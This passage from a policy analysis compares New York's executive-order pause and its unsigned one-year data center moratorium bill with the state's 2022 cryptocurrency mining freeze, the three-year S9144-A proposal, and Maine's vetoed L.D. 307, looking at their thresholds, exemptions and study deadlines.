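The state extended the original 30-day comment period by two weeks but did not schedule hearings at this stage, according to readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), an advocates' press release. The 56 legislators had requested far more. Senator Krueger said in the New York State Senate release that average New Yorkers, if asked whether they knew they could comment, would look at you "like you have three heads". The public will get another chance to comment on the draft statement, and the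 order requires a hearing before the study is final.

The PSC held a technical conference on 28 October. Presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026), an Earthjustice press release. On 16 November, Earthjustice asked the PSC to hold another conference on renewable power.

The Sierra Club wants the study to also cover data centers that generate their own power. In a November report, it estimated that gas plants proposed to serve data centers directly could emit up to 510 million tons of carbon dioxide a year nationally, while data centers on the grid could add 170 million tons a year by 2030. The first figure assumes that developers build every plant and run it as modeled, which is unlikely. But the Sierra Club is right that a study focused on grid connections could miss a large source of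 pollution.

### The order's other measures

The order also gives state agencies several tasks:

- Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had until 12 September to publish guidance for towns negotiating with data center developers. It has issued a policy outline, according to Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline*.
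- The Department of Public Service had to form a working group on grid connections, which was due to report by 12 October.
- The department must consider a "New York Grid Acceleration Fund". Data centers might have to pay upfront for grid improvements and contribute to an insurance pool in case a project closes or never opens.
- DEC has until July 2027 to report on whether its rules on water withdrawals need to change for data centers.

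Hochul is also seeking to repeal the sales tax exemption for massive data centers, according to w.media's *New York imposes US’s first moratorium on new hyperscale data centers*. The Legislature would have to pass that repeal.

No lawsuit against the order appears to have been reported. A developer could argue that it conflicts with the deadlines in state permit law, which a governor cannot suspend just because she disagrees with them. In 1978, New York's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey that required some state employees to disclose their finances, because it made policy that belonged to the Legislature. The state could reply that Hochul is only directing how DEC handles applications while another agency does an environmental study. A developer might decide that suing is not worth the cost if the pause could end before the case does.

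### Why Hochul acted alone

Hochul's main public reason was that state agencies needed time to develop rules for data centers' energy and water use. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports that her office said an order was faster than working through the legislation with Assembly and Senate leaders. Her office also said she might still sign the bill. Speed is a convincing reason for issuing an order in July, but it does not explain why she still had not signed the bill in December.

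Foley & Lardner reports that a member of the governor's administration called the legislation complicated. The order let her keep the popular part of the bill, a pause on very large data centers, without accepting its rules on labor and renewable power. It also let her choose the exemptions. Hughes and Chayes note that the order exempts biomedical research and other uses that the bill might have affected.

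According to Foley & Lardner, lawyers have compared the order to Hochul's handling of congestion pricing, a toll on driving into central Manhattan. She paused the toll in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and later brought it back at a lower price. The Legislature's toll policy was already law, but the data center bill is unsigned, so she can use it to negotiate changes before she accepts any of it.

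Accounts from July differ on where those negotiations were heading. Phillips Lytle's *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above* (2026) says the order resulted from discussions between Hochul and legislators. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that she was still working with the Legislature. But Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* says she will probably veto the bill by the end of the year, since the order is already in place.

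### The case against any pause

Business groups and construction unions objected to the order for much the same reason they had opposed the bill's freeze. Stacey Sikes, acting president of the Long Island Association, said the global AI race "will not pause for New York" and investment would go elsewhere. Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said Hochul should have set guardrails for data centers instead of stopping them.

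New York is a small part of the data center industry, which makes it easier for companies to build elsewhere. Virginia, the largest market, had 11,275 MW in operation, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The pause is therefore unlikely to slow AI development much, but it could reduce construction jobs and tax revenue in the state. These losses are hard to estimate because developers would never have built many of the projects in NYISO's queue, even without the pause.

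The order's exemptions should reduce the harm to manufacturers and hospitals, but the order is worse for developers than the bill in one respect, because it has no end date. Davis Polk tells clients that their incomplete applications are on hold for "an indefinite period", which makes it difficult to arrange financing or sign construction contracts. Assembly Minority Leader Ed Ra, a Republican, said he understood the need for a deliberate approach but complained that New York's regulatory process causes long delays. His complaint applies especially to a pause that lasts as long as an environmental review.

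### Whether the bill is still needed

The sponsors welcomed the order but did not treat it as a replacement for the bill. Two weeks later, lawmakers still wanted a role in data center policy, according to *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026). Gonzalez spoke at the 2 December rally for the bill, Dalban reported.

Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, argues the order is too weak because it covers only data centers of 50 MW or more and has no renewable power target. Clara Vondrich, its senior policy counsel for climate, said Hochul "clearly needed a win" after weakening the state's climate law in the budget. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch pointed out that the order excludes smaller data centers that local residents have opposed.

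Hochul could fix some of these weaknesses without the bill. She could lower the threshold, and the PSC can already create separate rates for data centers. Earthjustice (2026) acknowledged in July that the PSC would develop many of the binding rules, and urged it to create a rate class for large power users. The bill would still affect rates, mainly by making separate data center rates mandatory.

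Labor rules most clearly need legislation. The order's guidance can encourage towns to ask for prevailing wages, but making them mandatory on ordinary private projects would take a law. The bill's renewable power targets would probably need one too, especially for data centers that are already operating. The proposed grid fund might make data centers support new clean power, but the department only has to consider it.

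The bill would also require new large data centers to pay for local improvements, whereas the order gives towns advice on how to negotiate for them. A city with several interested developers might get a good deal by negotiating, but a small town whose only large employer has just closed could be afraid to ask for much, even with the same advice.

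## What happened to comparable freezes in New York and Maine

New York has frozen permits once before to allow time for a study. In 2022 it paused some air permits for cryptocurrency mines, but DEC didn't publish a draft of the required study until six months after the pause ended. Two similar measures never took effect. Legislators merged a proposal for a three-year freeze in New York into the data center bill, and Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed her state's version in April 2026.

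### The 2022 cryptocurrency mining law

The Legislature passed the mining law in June 2022, and Hochul signed it that November, two weeks after winning election. The freeze took effect on 22 November (*N.Y. Envtl. Conserv. Law § 19-0331*, 2022).

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 6486-D* (2021) barred DEC for two years from issuing new air permits to power plants that burned "a carbon-based fuel" and supplied electricity "behind-the-meter" to cryptocurrency mines that use proof of work. Behind-the-meter electricity goes from the generator to the user without passing through the utility's meter. Proof of work is the method behind bitcoin, and Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) describes it as one of the two main ways to validate cryptocurrency transactions.

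The law had no size threshold. It covered a 5 MW mine with its own gas plant but not a 500 MW mine that bought all its power from the grid. The data center bill has nearly the opposite gap, because its utility test might miss a campus that generates all its own power.

During the 2022 freeze, DEC could still renew a plant's permit unless the renewal would let the mine use more electricity. The data center bill exempts renewals and changes to existing permits without that limit. Adding the limit would stop an operating data center from using the exemption to expand.

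The mining law also covered only applications filed after it took effect. It therefore did not apply to the two best-known plants, Greenidge on Seneca Lake and Digihost in North Tonawanda, according to *New York’s cryptomining law spotlights industry’s massive energy use, greenhouse gas emissions* (2022). It kept other companies from copying them. Several dozen mothballed power plants could have become cryptocurrency mines, but according to the article this was highly unlikely in the market of the time, with or without a freeze. The law is therefore poor evidence of how a freeze affects investment, though it is much better evidence of how long DEC takes to write a study.

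### How late the mining study was

The law gave DEC one year to finish a generic environmental impact statement on mining. DEC had to take comments on a draft for 120 days and hold a hearing in each of eight regions. The final version was due a year before the freeze ended, which would have given legislators a regular session to act on it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 November 2022 | Freeze begins |
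| 22 November 2023 | Final study due |
| 9 February 2024 | Comments close on the study's proposed scope |
| 10 April 2024 | DEC issues the final scope |
| 22 November 2024 | Freeze ends |
| May 2025 | DEC publishes the draft study |
| September 2025 | Comments close on the draft |

Eleven weeks after the final study was due, the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation was still taking comments on what the study would cover. A month before the freeze ended, there was no study, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024). The delay did not extend the freeze, because the law set a fixed end date, as the data center bill does.

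After the comment period on the draft, Earthjustice and 27 other groups urged DEC to finish the study as soon as possible, according to Reinvent Albany (2025). DEC appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, more than three years after it was due.

DEC took 30 months to produce the draft. If the data center report took as long and Hochul signed the bill on 15 December 2026, its draft would appear in June 2029, 18 months after permits would have resumed.

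That estimate may be too pessimistic. DEC spent nearly 17 of the 30 months getting to the final scope, which it announced in April 2024 (New York State Department of Environmental Conservation, 2024). The data center bill does not require this step, because its report would not have to follow the state's environmental review law. Writing the draft took about 13 more months. At that pace, DEC would publish a draft on data centers in mid-January 2028, just early enough to take comments for 120 days and meet the June deadline. But the data center report would also have to cover noise, farmland, electronic waste and tax breaks, which the mining law did not list.

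Even on the faster estimate, the draft would come out a month after the freeze ended. DEC could move faster if the governor made the report a priority, but its record gives little reason to expect a final version within the year.

The mining law's instructions were better than the data center bill's in two respects. DEC had to count the emissions from "each energy source" that supplied a mine, which clearly included power plants. It also had to study the social and economic costs and benefits of mining, while the data center bill leaves out jobs and tax revenue.

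### What happened to permits after the freeze

From 22 November 2024, DEC could again approve new power plants for mines, without even a draft of the study to guide it.

The best-documented permit decision since then concerns Greenidge, now called Vulcan. DEC refused to renew the plant's air permit in June 2022, and the mine kept running while the company fought the decision. In November 2025, DEC agreed to give the plant a new permit on condition that it reduce its emissions, according to WRVO's *Cryptominers in Finger Lakes region will get a new air permit* (2025). The parties withdrew the remaining appeal in December, and the court dismissed it in February 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

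Greenidge had applied before the law took effect, so the freeze never covered its application, and the end of the freeze did not make this permit possible. The law still hurt the company's case. A 2024 decision upholding DEC's refusal found that both the freeze and the required study supported the refusal, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*.

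Something similar could happen to a data center. If a developer pours foundations before the bill becomes law and is therefore exempt from the freeze, opponents of its air permit could still cite the new law as evidence that the state considers large data centers harmful. The exemption would allow DEC to approve the permit but would not require it to.

### The three-year proposal

Senator Krueger and Assemblymember Kelles introduced S9144 in February 2026. It would freeze state and local approvals for three years, according to *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction* (French, 2026). The amended version, *Senate Bill 9144-A* (New York State Senate, 2026), made three years the minimum.

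S9144-A had a single size threshold of 20 MW, and its definition of a data center avoided several problems in the combined bill:

- It covered sites "capable of using" 20 MW, so a developer could not escape by forecasting lower use.
- It covered only sites designed or intended to be "primarily engaged" in data processing and similar services, which would have kept out a hospital campus with a small server room.
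- It added together commonly controlled sites that were "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected", where the combined bill has only "the same site".
- It had no utility test, so a campus with its own power plant and wells would have counted.

Before any permits could resume, the state had to finish these steps:

1. DEC would publish an environmental impact report, no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law.
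2. The PSC would report within 18 months on how data centers affect electric and gas rates.
3. DEC would issue regulations to reduce the harm identified in its report, no sooner than three years after the law took effect.
4. The PSC would issue any orders needed to make data centers pay the costs they cause, also no sooner than three years.
5. Another 90 days would pass.

If S9144-A had become law on 15 December 2026, it would have taken effect 30 days later, and no large data center could have received a new approval before 14 April 2030. Under the combined bill, the earliest approval date would be 15 December 2027.

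S9144-A also set minimum times for DEC's report and regulations but no deadline for either, so the freeze would have lasted as long as DEC took. The mining study would have given developers good reason to expect it to last more than three years.

Data centers already under construction would still have been subject to the freeze. DLA Piper pointed out that the first version covered any further permits they needed. The amended version kept that effect by applying to all pending and future applications, except those for renewals or changes to existing approvals. A company that had finished its building but still needed one local approval to open it could have had to wait until 2030.

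### What changed in the one-year bill

The combined bill does not restrict local permits and exempts projects that have started construction. It also drops the requirement to write new rules before permits resume. Instead, legislators put many rules into the bill itself, including the renewable-power targets and the separate utility rates.

The best defense of the shorter freeze is that the combined bill already settles much of what the state will require of data centers. Under S9144-A, the agencies needed three years because they had to study data centers and then decide on those requirements. The defense is weaker for noise, water and the choice of sites, where the state would still rely on DEC's report for recommendations.

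S9144-A would have applied its rate rules to the New York Power Authority and the Long Island Power Authority by name. The drafters of the combined bill did not carry that wording over, and neither authority appears in its rate sections.

S9144-A made the other change before the bills were merged, replacing the original bill's generic environmental impact statement with an "environmental impact report". The study's weaker legal status was therefore not part of the June compromise.

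Legislators incorporated Krueger's bill into the text they passed on 4 June, according to BSS's *New York state legislature passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Three days earlier, Food & Water Watch was still promoting the three-year version as the "strongest-in-the-nation moratorium bill".

Speaker Heastie called the bill a compromise and said legislators had "talked to many other stakeholders" (King, 2026, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*). He did not specifically explain why they chose a one-year freeze instead of a two-year one, and the sponsors do not appear to have done so either.

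Local economic development officials also objected at the time. Mark Masse, who heads Genesee County's economic development agency, accused the Legislature of trying to "thwart home rule". In a statement that King quoted, Masse said that a data center proposed by the developer Stream in the town of Alabama could break ground within weeks if it got local approvals. S9144-A would have blocked those approvals, but the combined bill would not. The combined bill would also exempt the project from the freeze if Stream lawfully started construction before the bill took effect.

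### Maine's bill

Maine's L.D. 307 was the closest any state had come to a moratorium before New York's bill passed. The Maine House passed L.D. 307 by 79–62 and the Senate by 21–13, the Sun Journal reported.

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred state agencies and municipalities from accepting an application from a data center "with a load of 20 megawatts or more", or issuing it a permit, until 1 November 2027. The amendment did not define "load", so it would have raised the same questions as New York's "peak demand". It had no exemption for construction already underway.

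Maine's freeze would have started in the summer and lasted about 15 months, because ordinary laws there take effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns. News reports usually called it an 18-month moratorium, counting from April.

The bill would also have created a Data Center Coordination Council, chaired by the state's energy commissioner. Its 13 other members would have included officials, utilities, an environmental group, a labor organization and the Wabanaki Alliance, which represents tribes in Maine. The council would have had to meet at least five times, take public comments on its draft findings and report by 1 February 2027, nine months before the freeze was due to end. The energy committee could then have proposed legislation based on the report that same year.

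Maine's study would have been far smaller than New York's. The council would have considered electricity costs, grid reliability, water and land use, but it would not have had to measure the noise or pollution from each data center. Maine's bill provided $95,000 for outside help, whereas New York's bill provides no money for its study.

### Governor Mills's veto

In her veto letter, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" because of data centers' effects on the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, and wrote that she would have signed it with that exemption.

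The Androscoggin Mill had closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop it had failed. Mills said the data center would bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The Maine Monitor's *Proposed Maine data center ban would kill plans* reported that it would occupy a million square feet of the mill and that groundbreaking was planned for July. Mills argued that reusing the mill's buildings, water system and electrical equipment would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

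Legislators had tried and failed to add an exemption process aimed at projects in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, called the veto "simply wrong".

Mills cited letters of support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. The developer had solicited local letters to give her "cover" for the veto, according to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026). The signers may well have meant what they wrote, since the town had worked on the project for two years, but letters gathered by a developer are weak evidence that residents widely shared that view.

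The Legislature failed to override the veto on 29 April, so Maine's freeze did not take effect. The same day, Mills issued an executive order creating a council to study data centers, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

### What became of the Jay project

The project stalled anyway. By 12 June, seven weeks after the veto, Sentinel Data Centers had pulled out as the planned operator, according to New England Public Media's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). The mill's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, was looking for another partner. Bruns, in *SHUTDOWN 2.0*, attributes the setback to resistance to data centers. If that is right, the political fight may have hurt the project even though the moratorium failed.

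In November, JGT2 applied for new permits to restart the project (Valigra 2026, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*). A day later, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). JGT2 scheduled an open house for 10 December to answer questions about the plan (The Maine Monitor, *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*).

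The New York bill's exemption for construction already begun would not have covered the Jay project in April, when it had a contract and several permits but was still three months from groundbreaking. The bill also has no exemption for projects with local support or for the reuse of old industrial sites, so a similar project at a closed New York factory would have to wait.

However, a New York developer in the same position would have had more time. Mills had ten days to act on Maine's bill, while New York's bill was still unsigned six months after it passed. A project due to break ground in July 2026 could have qualified for the exemption by keeping to its schedule, provided the governor's separate order did not delay its permits.

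The construction test is also harder to manipulate than an exemption for a favored project, because an inspector can check whether a builder has poured foundations, while an exemption requires a governor or legislature to judge whether a project deserves special treatment. The project that Mills protected in Jay lost its operator within two months, which illustrates the risk of that judgment. Hochul could still ask for an exemption like the one Mills wanted. In New York, she could negotiate it as a chapter amendment and sign the bill.

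### How the four measures compare

| | 2022 mining law | S9144-A | Maine's bill | The data center bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size threshold | None | 20 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals stopped | DEC air permits | State and local | State and local | DEC only |
| Applications already pending | Exempt | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Construction already begun | No specific rule | Frozen | Frozen | Exempt |
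| Length of freeze | Two years | At least three years and three months | About 15 months | One year |
| When the study was due | One year before the freeze ended | Before the freeze ended, with no fixed date | Nine months before the freeze ended | Six months after the freeze ends |
| Outcome | In force from 2022 to 2024 | Merged into the data center bill | Vetoed | Unsigned |

All four measures combine a temporary freeze with a study, and the three aimed at data centers set the same minimum size. The data center bill has the shortest freeze and is the only one whose study is due after permits resume. S9144-A is the only one that would have kept permits frozen until the state had written new rules.

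An alternative to a longer freeze is to ask for a smaller study with an earlier deadline, as Maine did. Mills's replacement council began meeting in June 2026 and is due to report in early January 2027, according to New England Public Media. New York legislators could similarly ask DEC for a short first report, due before the freeze ends, on where data centers should and should not go, and leave the noise readings and waste figures for later.
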